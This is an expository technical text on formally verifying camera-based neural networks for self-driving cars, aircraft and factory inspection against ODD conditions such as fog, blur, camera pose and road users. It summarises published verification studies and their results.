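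A box constraint can cover faint, distant rain streaks. A falling drop crosses a pixel during only a small part of the exposure, so it brightens the pixel only slightly, and separate streaks are almost independent of each other. A bound of a few brightness levels per pixel might be enough. But a drop a few centimetres from the lens changes hundreds of pixels at once by far more than that.

Falling snow has similar effects, but its particles are larger and slower. The fog formula can again model the haze over distant objects if the ODD states an MOR for snow. Snow on the ground covers lane markings and changes the colour of the whole scene, and modelling these changes requires a simulator or learned image model.

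### Blur as a stand-in for water, dirt and motion

Engineers often use blur to represent a wet, greasy or out-of-focus lens. Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the table of weights is called the kernel. Paterson and colleagues used bell-shaped weights whose width grew with the strength of the blur. The weights depend on the width in a complicated way, and the researchers tested this blur but did not verify it.

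Brückner and Lomuscio made blur easier to verify by fixing the kernel and varying how much of it to apply:

x = (1 − z) × c + z × (blurred c), with z between 0 and 1.

As the strength z increases, the image moves along a straight line in pixel space, as it does with haze on a flat sign, and a layer in front of the network can compute the image from z. For example, a three-pixel motion blur at full strength (z = 1) turns a bright pixel of 0.8 between two dark ones of 0.2 into (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. At z = 0.5, the pixel's value is 0.6, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4.

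However, the intermediate images differ from real motion blur. At z = 0.5, a nine-pixel blur produces a sharp picture with a smeared copy on top, while a real blur of half the length has equal weights on about five pixels. Blur on the road also varies across the frame, since objects near the edge move through the image faster than objects straight ahead, and a raindrop affects only the area behind it. A proof with this constraint therefore covers one direction and pattern of uniform smearing, but not "rain" or "a dirty lens".

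Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, tested how far such proofs extend. They let every weight in the kernel vary separately and added independent noise of up to 0.04 to the pixels. They found failures in at most 53% of cases on any of five networks with fixed kernels, but in 65% to 99% with the wider set, even though they counted only images that still looked similar to the original. Passing the fixed-kernel test is therefore little evidence that a network can handle similar kinds of blur.

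However, some of these failures are not possible photographs. The definition does not require the weights to add up to 1, so some kernels also brighten the picture, in one of the researchers' examples to more than twice its original brightness. Real lens blur spreads light without creating any, so engineers using this approach should require the weights to sum to 1. This condition is easy to include because it is linear.

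### Network sizes and guarantees in 2025 and 2026

The closest match to a measured physical condition comes from outside road transport. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Hebrew University and the company Elbit Systems, verified part of an airborne wildfire detector that uses an infrared camera. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, and the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The exact spread varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function for the spread, which it had checked in the laboratory.

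The function was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. The network's inputs are the fire's position within the pixel (two numbers), the width of the blur and the fire's intensity. They connected this network to the detector. Each query then checked, for one recorded background, whether the detector would report the fire for every combination of the four values in the permitted ranges. The verifier proved 548 cases, found failures in 212 and reached the four-hour limit on each of the remaining 1,251.

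The imitating network does not match the manufacturer's function exactly. Its measured errors were below the sensor's noise level, but the proof does not account for them, and Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying the imitating network to future work. If they could prove a bound on the error, they could add that much noise to each of the 25 pixels and obtain an over-approximation of the manufacturer's function.

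They also checked a simpler property with one varying number, that making a fire up to twice as intense never lowers the detector's confidence. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases, each in under five minutes. The property held in 56% of them and failed in the rest.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks steering networks under changes in brightness and vertical motion blur. The table compares the scale of these studies.

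| Study | What varies | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brückner and Lomuscio | Strength of one blur | ResNet18, 11.7 million parameters, 32 × 32 colour images | 42 of 50 cases proved for a horizontal three-pixel motion blur up to full strength; 8 failures |
| Duong and colleagues | Every kernel weight, plus pixel noise | 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters, up to 9,408 input numbers | Failures in 65% to 99% of cases |
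| Refaeli and colleagues | Position, blur width and intensity | 92,481 parameters, 25 × 25 pixels in two frames | 548 proved, 212 failures, 1,251 unresolved |
| *Scalable and Interpretable Verification* | Brightness and motion blur | NvidiaNet and ResNet18 | Under one second per check; NvidiaNet failed one requirement |
| Ghalan and colleagues | Strength of fog, night or low sun at each point of a route | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs | 5 of 12 combinations of network, road and condition proved |

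The number of varying quantities affects the difficulty of verification at least as much as the size of the network. Brückner and Lomuscio settled every case on a network with 11.7 million parameters because only one quantity varied. The wildfire detector is over a hundred times smaller, but most of its cases with four varying quantities timed out. When only one quantity varies, the verifier can split that quantity's range into short intervals and check each separately. Ghalan and colleagues used 16 intervals for each point on the road. With only four intervals, the calculated limit on the steering error in one case was 7% above the tolerance.

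The guarantees also differ in kind. Ghalan and colleagues proved a limit on the average steering error along a route, not on each frame, and let the strength of the fog change freely from one point to the next. On the arterial road, the network trained on all the conditions drove its laps successfully in fog and at night but failed this check in both conditions, because some sequence of strengths would push the average error too high.

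These methods cannot yet handle networks for full-size camera images. Liu, Chi and colleagues report in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (2026) that even a basic calculation of ranges for YOLO, a widely used object detector, can need more than 5,000 GB of memory at 640 × 640 pixels. They therefore sample images at random from a small ball around an original image and give a statistical guarantee. By their formula, about 2,440 samples are enough for 99.9% confidence that the network's output stays within an estimated range for at least 99% of images in the ball. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives similar guarantees for networks that label every pixel. Some of its experiments darken pixels by up to 5/255, which is much less than the darkening at dusk.

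An engineer could apply the same sampling to the fog constraint by drawing densities at random. The error with the truck covers roughly 8% of the density range, so the engineer would almost certainly find an error like it. But a guarantee for 99% of densities allows the network to fail throughout the remaining 1%, and a car may drive for an hour in fog whose density falls within that 1%.

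## Writing constraints for road geometry and camera position

Lane width, bends, slopes and the car's position change which part of the scene a pixel shows, while fog and dusk change its brightness. The equations for the geometry are simple and accurate, but they give positions in the image. Most of the difficulty lies in converting these into the pixel values a verifier needs.

### From metres to pixels

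The standard model is the pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point on its way to the sensor. A point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

u = f × X / Z and v = f × Y / Z,

where u and v are its distances in pixels to the right of the image centre and below it, and f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lane 3.7 metres wide spans 185 pixels at a distance of 20 metres and 74 pixels at 50 metres. (Real lenses also bend straight lines a little. Engineers measure this distortion and correct it first.)

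To use the lane-width predicate, an engineer also needs the distance Z, which the camera's height supplies. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the road surface 20 metres ahead appears 75 pixels below the horizon, and the surface 50 metres ahead appears 30 pixels below it. Both 185/75 and 74/30 are about 2.47, and in general

lane width = camera height × (width in pixels / pixels below the horizon).

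The predicate "at least 3.7 metres" therefore means a ratio of at least 2.47 at any distance.

Small errors in the camera's position matter a great deal. If heavy luggage lowers the camera by 5 centimetres, the ratio of lane width to camera height is 2.47 for a lane 3.58 metres wide. If braking tips the car's nose down by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 17 pixels, and an engineer who assumes the horizon has not moved will calculate a lane width of almost 9 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Measuring the lane at two distances avoids the error from braking. The two widths in the image differ by 111 pixels and the two rows by 45, and 111/45 is again 2.47, wherever the horizon is.

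On a bend of radius R, the lane shifts sideways by about Z²/(2R) metres at distance Z, or f × Z/(2R) pixels in the image. At the speed-sign ODD's radius limit of 500 metres, the shift is 20 pixels at 20 metres and 50 pixels at 50 metres. Gradients are harder to handle because the flat-road formula doesn't hold for them. If the road starts to climb at 3% just in front of the car, its surface 50 metres ahead is level with the camera and appears on the horizon.

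The sign reader doesn't need the limits on lane width and curvature, but a network that steers needs both. It also needs limits that the ODD doesn't include, on the car's heading and position in its lane.

### Why a range of positions gives a curved set of images

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in one row show asphalt at 0.2 and a white line, exactly one pixel wide, at 0.8. As the car drifts and the line crosses the three pixels, the image changes from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and then to (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). This path has a corner in the space of pixel values. The midpoint between its two ends is (0.5, 0.2, 0.5), an image of two faint lines with a gap, which no position of the car produces. In a full image, many pixels brighten and darken at different moments, so the path bends almost everywhere. Haze on a flat sign was easier to constrain because it moved the image along a straight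 line.

As with fog, a box around these images is too loose. It lets each pixel range independently from 0.2 to 0.8, so it includes images of bare asphalt, in which a lane detector should not report a line.

The remedy is to cut the range of positions into short pieces. If the line moves by at most half a pixel from its first position, the first pixel stays between 0.5 and 0.8 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The faintest image in this smaller box is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), which still has a visible line. But the pieces have to be very short, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a line 20 metres ahead moves by half a pixel when the car shifts one centimetre sideways or turns by 0.03 degrees.

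### Yang and Rinard's proof by tiles

Yang and Rinard used this idea to bound a network's error over every position of a camera on a simple road. The road is straight and flat, with a centre line and two side lines. The camera's height is fixed at 20 units, where one unit is roughly 5 centimetres. The state space has two dimensions:

- the camera's offset from the centre line, from −40 to 40 units (about 2 metres either way);
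- its viewing angle, from −60 to 60 degrees.

The network receives a 32 × 32 grey image and estimates both numbers.

Their observation process, the counterpart of the sensing map, traces a ray from each pixel into the scene and takes the brightness where it lands. Brightness is 0 for sky, 0.3 for road, 0.7 for the centre line and 1 for the side lines, and it changes gradually over a short distance at each edge of the paint. There is no noise, so each state produces exactly one image.

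The proof has five steps.

1. Divide the state space into cells. Yang and Rinard used cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.
2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u. For the offset, these are simply the edges of the cell.
3. Find a box that contains every image from the cell. (The images from one cell form a "tile" of the input space.)
4. Calculate the lowest and highest outputs, l′ and u′, that the network can give for any image in the box.
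5. The error anywhere in the cell is then at most e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output for the cell's box lies between 9.7 and 10.6. The error is at most the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.7, which is 0.6. The largest such value over all cells bounds the error for the whole state space.

A proof like this could easily go wrong at the third step, because sampling a few camera positions in each cell might miss a pixel's brightest or darkest value. Yang and Rinard avoided sampling by using the fact that their road's brightness depends only on the distance from the centre line. They needed only the leftmost and rightmost points that a pixel's ray reaches as the camera moves within the cell. These occur either at a corner of the cell or where the ray points straight across the road, so a short calculation finds them exactly. The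 boxes together therefore over-approximate the set of images this model camera can produce.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound on the error, all states | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |
| Difference between bound and sampled error, in 99% of the state space | below 1.41 units (7 cm) | below 1.9° |

The largest offset error is thus between 46 and 63 centimetres, which is a lot in a lane 2.5 metres wide. The network makes large errors in most of the cells with large bounds, so loose boxes are not the main reason for the high bound. Over 99% of the state space, the proved bound on the offset error is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. Because every cell has its own bound, an engineer could find the worst cells and exclude those positions from the claim.

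Even a perfect network gets an error bound as wide as the cell, so smaller cells give tighter bounds, but there are more of them to check. Total running time rose again when cells were larger than 0.2 units and degrees, because many more ReLUs could be either on or off within a single box, which made each calculation harder.

Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether an image belongs to the feasible input set. But they can easily search the list of boxes for one that contains the image, and that box's bound then applies to nearby images that the camera could have produced.

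### What each added dimension costs

The grid had 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells. Finding the lowest and highest values of the two outputs meant solving four optimisation problems per cell, which took about 15 hours in total on 40 processors.

If the camera's pitch also varies, and its range is divided into 100 steps, there are 100 times as many cells and the calculation takes two months at the same speed. Adding roll and camera height, with 100 steps each, increases the time to about 1,700 years. Lane width, curvature and gradient, which an ODD does mention, would each add another dimension. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few dimensions and a camera that can be modelled precisely.

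The problem gets worse at higher resolution, because the same camera rotation shifts the image by more pixels. The camera in that work has a focal length of only 6.25 pixels, so a pixel near the centre covers about 9 degrees and a turn of 0.1 degrees hardly changes the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the same turn shifts the image by almost two pixels.

An engineer can save work by dropping dimensions that don't affect the correct output, if the verifier can handle the extra images, or by splitting only the cells whose bounds are too high. Allowing for noise adds few cells. If each pixel can be off by up to 0.01, the engineer widens every box by 0.01 on each side, although wider boxes give looser bounds.

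### An approach cone for runway detection

The fullest published translation of an ODD into properties of images comes from aviation. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. Later stages of the system use the runway's corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The team, which included engineers from Airbus and the French railway company SNCF, started from the geometry of a landing. The aircraft must be inside a "generic landing approach cone", which has six parameters:

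| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | distance along the centre line to the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | steepness of the line from the aircraft to the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | how far the aircraft is to one side, as an angle at the aiming point |
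| Yaw | −10° to 10° | direction of the nose relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | nose up or down |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | tilt of the wings |

Two matrices turn these numbers into pixel coordinates. The extrinsic matrix converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates relative to the camera, and the intrinsic matrix, which contains the focal length, projects them onto the image.

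The cone's limits can be roughly converted to pixels by assuming a focal length of 1,000 pixels, level wings and a camera that points straight along the aircraft's axis. Yaw and lateral path angle can together put the aiming point 14 degrees to one side, or about 250 pixels from the centre. Vertically, it can be anywhere from about 65 pixels below the centre to 100 above it. The start of a runway 45 metres wide is 9 pixels across at the far end of the cone and 72 at half a nautical mile. An engineer could write all of this as limits on the position of a bounding box.

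The near end of the cone is 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point, which is 300 metres down the runway. Under these definitions, an aircraft there is already 152 metres past the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't capture the whole runway. The team later made full visibility a condition of the ODD, which excludes this part of the cone without changing the number in the table.

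Geometry limits where the runway appears but not what it looks like. At this stage, the image-level ODD was the infinite set of all images that could occur during a landing at a very large number of airports, which Cappi and colleagues call "unexploitable". To narrow it down, they asked domain experts which things in the picture matter, and sorted the answers into four groups:

- **Primary concepts** must be present, or the object is not a runway. They include the four-sided outline, a clear border with the ground around it, and the main markings.
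- **Secondary concepts** support a detection but may be missing, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
- **Tertiary concepts** should make no difference. Vegetation, mountains and nearby water belong here.
- **Quaternary concepts** rule a runway out. Cars and a central divider, for example, indicate a motorway.

A verifier can't use these groups directly because they are lists of words. An engineer can use them to decide which variation a proof should allow, such as changes in the colour of the grass but not in the outline of the runway. Even primary concepts can be too small for the camera to resolve at a distance. The stripes at the start of the runway, known as the "piano", are each roughly 1.8 metres wide, so at three nautical miles each one covers a third of a pixel in the camera described above. At that distance, a runway may look like a stretch of motorway.

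Cappi and colleagues did not go on to write constraints for a verifier. They built a set of images called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), mostly synthetic views from Google Earth Studio with some frames from real landing videos, and stated four data quality requirements for it:

- **Source suitability:** the source of the images must be appropriate for the task. The team left a proper comparison of synthetic and real images to future work.
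- **Completeness:** the images must cover the operating conditions. The training positions were spread across the whole cone, at airports around the world.
- **Representativeness:** each parameter must cover its full range and follow the specified distribution. The team found few images with a large runway, which could weaken the network close to the ground. In the real footage, the runway was more often towards the lower right, probably because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.
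- **Accuracy:** the labels must be right. Here, the projection was a great help, since the software calculated the runway's corners from the known position of the aircraft.

However well it meets these requirements, a finite set of images is still an under-approximation.

The most useful part of the study for other engineers may be the list of restrictions that went back to the people responsible for the whole system:

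- The airport's runway must have a piano.
- The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway.
- The whole runway must be visible.
- The weather must be clear, and it must be day.

The second restriction is another case where one image needs two different outputs. Between two parallel runways, the image is the same whichever one the pilot intends to use, so the detector can't tell which runway to select. The fourth restriction was added because Google Earth Studio couldn't generate bad weather or realistic nights. The team no longer needed it after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can generate both. An assessor who reads "clear daylight only" in an ODD should ask whether the limit comes from the network or from the software that generated the images.

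### A fixed camera in a car factory

Much of this work is unnecessary if the camera and the object barely move. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, argue that the railway industry should adopt ODDs for all its AI systems. Their example is the inspection of welds for the carmaker Renault, a test case in the French research programme Confiance.ai. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part (−30 to 30 degrees) and its shift (up to 5 millimetres).

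These limits are already close to conditions on pixels. Suppose the camera looks straight down at the part from 50 centimetres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A shift of 5 millimetres always moves the part's image by 10 pixels, because the distance never changes. Rotating the part simply rotates its image. Rotation still produces a large, curved set of images, since turning the part by 30 degrees moves a point 200 pixels from the centre by about 104 pixels. But the limits involve only three dimensions, two for the shift and one for the rotation, and no perspective distortion.

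Brightness is simpler still, apart from its unit. Confiance.ai's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* gives the limits as 60 to 140 "lumens". A lumen measures the light that a lamp gives off, so it can't describe an image. The numbers may refer to the average pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If so, the condition on an image with n pixels is

60 ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n ≤ 140,

which is linear, so some verifiers could use it as it stands. Blur, by contrast, "can be variable", which sets no limit at all. That is a serious omission, because ETAIA's *Renault Welding inspection* lists blur among the changes that the network has to withstand, and gives missed defects a safety cost. An engineer would have to obtain a maximum blur from the factory before attempting a proof.

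### Camera motion in front of a flat surface

Road signs, lane markings and runways are all flat, and for flat surfaces there is a formula that connects any two views. It is called a homography. A point at (u₀, v₀) in the first view appears in the second at

u = (h₁u₀ + h₂v₀ + h₃) / (h₇u₀ + h₈v₀ + h₉)

v = (h₄u₀ + h₅v₀ + h₆) / (h₇u₀ + h₈v₀ + h₉),

where the nine numbers h₁ to h₉ depend on the camera's movement and on the position of the surface. An engineer can therefore take one photograph and calculate what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different place, without knowing how bright the paint is. If the camera only turns and doesn't change its position, the formula holds for scenes that aren't flat as well.

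The division creates perspective. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by 5 degrees, the centre pixel shows what was previously 87 pixels to the side. The pixel 500 pixels out on that side shows what was previously 114 pixels further out.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) turned this formula into constraints for a verifier. They treat each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement. In one of their examples, a pixel on a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10 degrees. They sample this curve, fit straight lines above and below it, and then move the lines outwards until the curve certainly lies between them. To find how far to move them, they calculate the maximum rate at which the pixel's value can change. For example, if a value can change by at most 2 per degree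 and equals 0.5 at two samples 0.01 degrees apart, it can't fall below 0.49 between them.

The resulting limits are linear in the camera's movement, so the verifier keeps the angle as a variable that all pixels share. This is an advantage over Yang and Rinard's boxes, in which every pixel varies independently.

The networks did badly in tests by Durand and colleagues, who used 100 images from each of several standard benchmarks and let the camera turn by up to 5 degrees or move by up to one metre, around or along one axis at a time. For German traffic signs, they couldn't certify any image under any of the six movements, although 178 of the checks ran out of time without a result. The black border that appears when an image moves might have confused the networks, so the team also tried filling it with a reflection of the picture, which made no difference. On handwritten digits, the share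 of certified images fell from 76% for turns of up to 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

They also tested a classifier trained on LARD that decides whether a runway is visible. They certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree, although the approach cone allows 10 degrees of yaw in each direction. The network was not trained to withstand camera movement, so a better one may be possible, but at present proofs cover much less than the ODD requires.

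Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, designed their pose-estimation network to fit the guarantee they wanted to prove. They wrote the pinhole camera as a kind of neural network whose fixed weights come from the focal length and the shape of a known flat object. Its input is the six numbers that give the camera's position and orientation, and its output is a black-and-white image of the object. They then used this model to train a second network that recovers the six numbers from the image, and proved a limit on its error.

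A slow-vehicle sign needs only 2 polygons in this model, and a set of runway markings needs 19. Even so, for images of 640 × 480 pixels, one layer of the model has 6.1 million units for the sign and 47.3 million for the runway. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a real sign with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and the errors stayed within the proven limit.

The guarantee holds only if the object is fully visible, the camera stays within a set range of positions, and the difference between the real and the calculated image stays within a fixed limit. Other objects in view count towards that difference unless the software can mask them out. Positions that produce the same image must also be close together. If a sign looks the same upside down, for instance, the engineer has to exclude one of the two orientations.

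### Bounds on everything a renderer can show

A homography can't describe how the view of a street changes as the car moves, because a street isn't flat and a parked van slides across the houses behind it. Some researchers therefore calculate bounds for a complete 3D scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that software fits to photographs of a real or simulated place. An ordinary renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, with nearer blobs covering those behind. *Abstract Rendering* replaces each step with a version that works on ranges, so it takes a range of camera positions and returns a lower and an upper bound on the brightness of every pixel.

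Two steps needed special treatment: inverting a matrix to determine each blob's shape in the image, and sorting the blobs by distance. If the camera's position is uncertain, several blobs could be the nearest one, and a simple calculation may count all of them at full strength, which turns the upper bound white. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, which gives the same image as sorting when the camera is fixed and much tighter bounds when it moves.

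The table shows some of the results. The gap is the average distance between the darkest and brightest colours allowed for a pixel, and a gap of 1.73 would allow any colour. Random sampling of camera positions slightly underestimates the true gap.

| Scene | Camera movement from the starting position, each way | Image size | Running time | Gap, calculated | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
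| Lego bulldozer | turn of 0.3 radians (17°), in 60 parts | 80 × 80 | 138 minutes | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 10 units along one axis, in 200 parts | 72 × 72 | 82 minutes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Airport | turn of 0.001 radians (0.06°) | 160 × 160 | 20 minutes | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Real garden | 0.05 units along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 minutes | 1.10 | 0.08 |

After much splitting, the calculated gap for the bulldozer is not far above the sampled one. For the airport, the calculated gap is about 20 times the sampled one, even though the camera hardly moves. The bounds for the garden permit most colours in most pixels, and few networks could pass a check on such a wide set of images. Splitting the range into more parts narrows the gap, but slowly. With 100 parts instead of 200, the gap for the pine trees was 0.47 and the calculation took 48 minutes.

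An earlier method for scenes made of triangles handles only changes in the camera's position, not its direction. Li and colleagues' method was up to 14 times faster in their comparison, although its average gap was often larger.

A second paper, *Abstract Rendering* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), extended the method to scenes with up to a million blobs and to neural radiance fields, in which a network stores the colour and density of every point in space. It also passed the bounds on to other networks, including the classifier ResNet, the object detector YOLO and a network that estimates the camera's position. In one example, a camera circles an aeroplane, and the method finds the range of angles from which the classifier is guaranteed to recognise it. The paper reports that its bounds exceed the sampled ranges by up to 3%, far less than in the airport and garden scenes above. It also describes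 earlier certificates for camera motion, which relied on adding random variation to the camera's position, needed a dense 3D scan of the scene and covered only small movements.

These bounds cover only images the renderer can produce, so an engineer would still have to bound the scene model's error and add that bound to every pixel. A scene built from photographs also captures the conditions on the day, including parked cars, puddles and the angle of the sun. For an ODD such as "A-roads in daylight", an engineer would need either a separate scene for every stretch of road or a model that can generate roads nobody has photographed.

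## Handling road users and kinds of place with simulators and learned models

ODDs often include or exclude whole categories, such as pedestrians, animals, ambulances, roundabouts and road works. No equation gives the pixel values of a pedestrian in the way that the fog formula gives those of a hazy sign. Engineers therefore have to replace the category with scenes from a simulator, the outputs of a learned image model, a second network that recognises the category, or objects that a detector has found.

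### Why a category is not a set that a verifier can accept

Suppose a detector must report a pedestrian in every image that contains one. The input constraint would have to hold for images of a child half hidden by a parked car and of a man in a wheelchair, but not for an image of a statue. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss the same problem for stop signs and point out that anyone who could write such a condition on the pixels could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

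Limits on each pixel are even looser here than they were for fog. If a pedestrian can stand anywhere in the frame and wear anything from black to white, the smallest box containing all the pedestrian images is nearly the whole input space, including images of empty streets. Linear inequalities also fail. If the set they define contains an image of a person on the left pavement and another of the same person on the right, it also contains blends of the two images, in which the person appears faintly in both places.

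Dividing the category into small pieces, as Yang and Rinard did with camera positions, produces too many pieces. Khastgir's list has ten kinds of roundabout (five layouts, each with or without signals). Combining these with the presence or absence of road works, six levels of rain including none, three levels of light, and four types of road user, each present or absent, gives 10 × 2 × 6 × 3 × 16 = 5,760 combinations. Each combination is still a category, not a set of arrays. If a pedestrian can stand in 100 places, face eight ways and wear a coat in one of 20 colours, there are 16,000 variants of one pedestrian and about 128 million variants of a pair.

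Traffic density is also hard to encode because a verifier's input set has a fixed number of dimensions, but each extra vehicle adds parameters for its position, size and colour. An engineer may need a separate query for each permitted number of vehicles.

### Sampling scenes from a simulator

Every object in a simulator is already modelled and labelled, so an engineer can describe a scene by its contents. *Scenic* (2018), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents a programming language for this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, for example a roundabout with one or two cyclists 5 to 30 metres ahead and a pedestrian within a metre of the kerb. Engineers sample scenes from the distribution to train a network on rare events, test it under different conditions or diagnose its failures. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same university, can also search the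 scene parameters for values that cause failures.

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 scenes and the network handles all of them correctly. If it failed in 0.1% of scenes or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

This is test evidence, not a proof, and it applies only to the simulator's images and the frequencies in the program. If the program puts an animal on the road in one scene out of 10,000, the 3,000 scenes probably include none.

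### A probabilistic model of the ODD

A test score depends on how often each kind of scene occurs in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Grossmann, 2024) had already reported an experiment in which choosing tests purely by combining attributes proved inconsistent and insufficient.

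Wiesbrock's remedy is to describe the ODD as an ontology, a structured list of things and their properties, and to give every combination of these a probability. The example is an ODD for driverless trains. Each entity, such as a signal or a crossing road, has attributes, and each attribute has classes that cover ranges of values. "Fast", for instance, might mean 50 to 150 km/h. The model also records how many of each entity can appear. A stretch of track has three to seven sections, and three of the four types of signal stand beside it.

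Nobody could enter all these probabilities by hand. If each section of track has four classes of length, four of curvature and two directions, the track alone has about 35 billion combinations. Wiesbrock therefore has the engineer enter only a rule for each dependency and the frequency of each class by itself, which weather services or railway institutes can often supply. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps these frequencies and follows the rules as closely as possible.

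For example, suppose 10% of scenes have snow and 30% are cold. If snow and cold were independent, 7% of all scenes would have snow in warm weather. With the rule that snow requires cold, the joint distribution is 10% cold with snow, 20% cold without snow and 70% warm without snow. The frequencies also have to be consistent with the rule. If the engineer entered 5% for cold by mistake, at least 5% of all scenes would have snow in warm weather.

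Other rules are looser. For example, high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. A noise setting determines how strictly these rules apply. The finished model is a Bayesian network, which draws attributes one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier draws. A test begins as a list of classes, such as "five sections, the first short and curved to the left". The program then picks a number from each class's range, and a simulator can turn the result into images.

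Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most p₀, when the true rate p is about half of that, the engineer needs at least

n = (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

tests. The numbers z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the system, and both are 1.645 for risks of 5%. A limit of 1% then requires about 3,100 tests. Detecting a person on the tracks 99.9999% of the time, a figure that Wiesbrock uses as an example, requires about 32 million.

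A system can meet the permitted miss rate on average but exceed it for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which is the permitted limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice that. An engineer can avoid this by setting the limit for each group and drawing separate test cases for each.

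Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments, even rough statistical models were significantly better than combinatorial test selection. The railway example includes a model and sample scenes but no test scores for a network. The scenes contain a track, two crossing roads, signals, a station, a wood, a train and two cars. The vehicles move independently, so a car doesn't slow down as it approaches the crossing, and Wiesbrock leaves modelling pedestrians to the reader. An earlier research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary model of this kind to create test scenes for a railway object detector. Wiesbrock plans to compare the method with conventional testing on a real AI system next.

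According to Wiesbrock, only statistics can establish the quality of a system that learns from examples. This goes too far for narrow requirements, because a trained network is a fixed function and verifiers have proved properties of such functions. It is more reasonable for pedestrian detection, where nobody expects a network to be perfect. Verification and statistics could also be combined, with a verifier proving a property for some of the classes and the model giving the share of driving that those classes represent.

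### Joining a generator to the network

A full driving simulator is too complicated for a verifier to analyse, but an image generator can itself be a neural network. Katz, Corso and colleagues connected a generator to the network they wanted to verify and treated the two as a single network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The input constraint is then a box in the generator's few parameters, as it was for haze, but the generator learns from examples instead of following a formula.

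The study's example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, guided by a camera on its right wing. The network receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula then calculates the steering angle from these two estimates. The generator learned from 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11.

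Katz and colleagues trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning and account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Since most verifiers can't handle the usual GAN designs, they then trained a simpler network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate the generator.

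The proof has four steps.

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the lowest and highest steering angle over all images that the generator can produce for it.
3. Find all the cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The method was inconclusive for cases where the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards.

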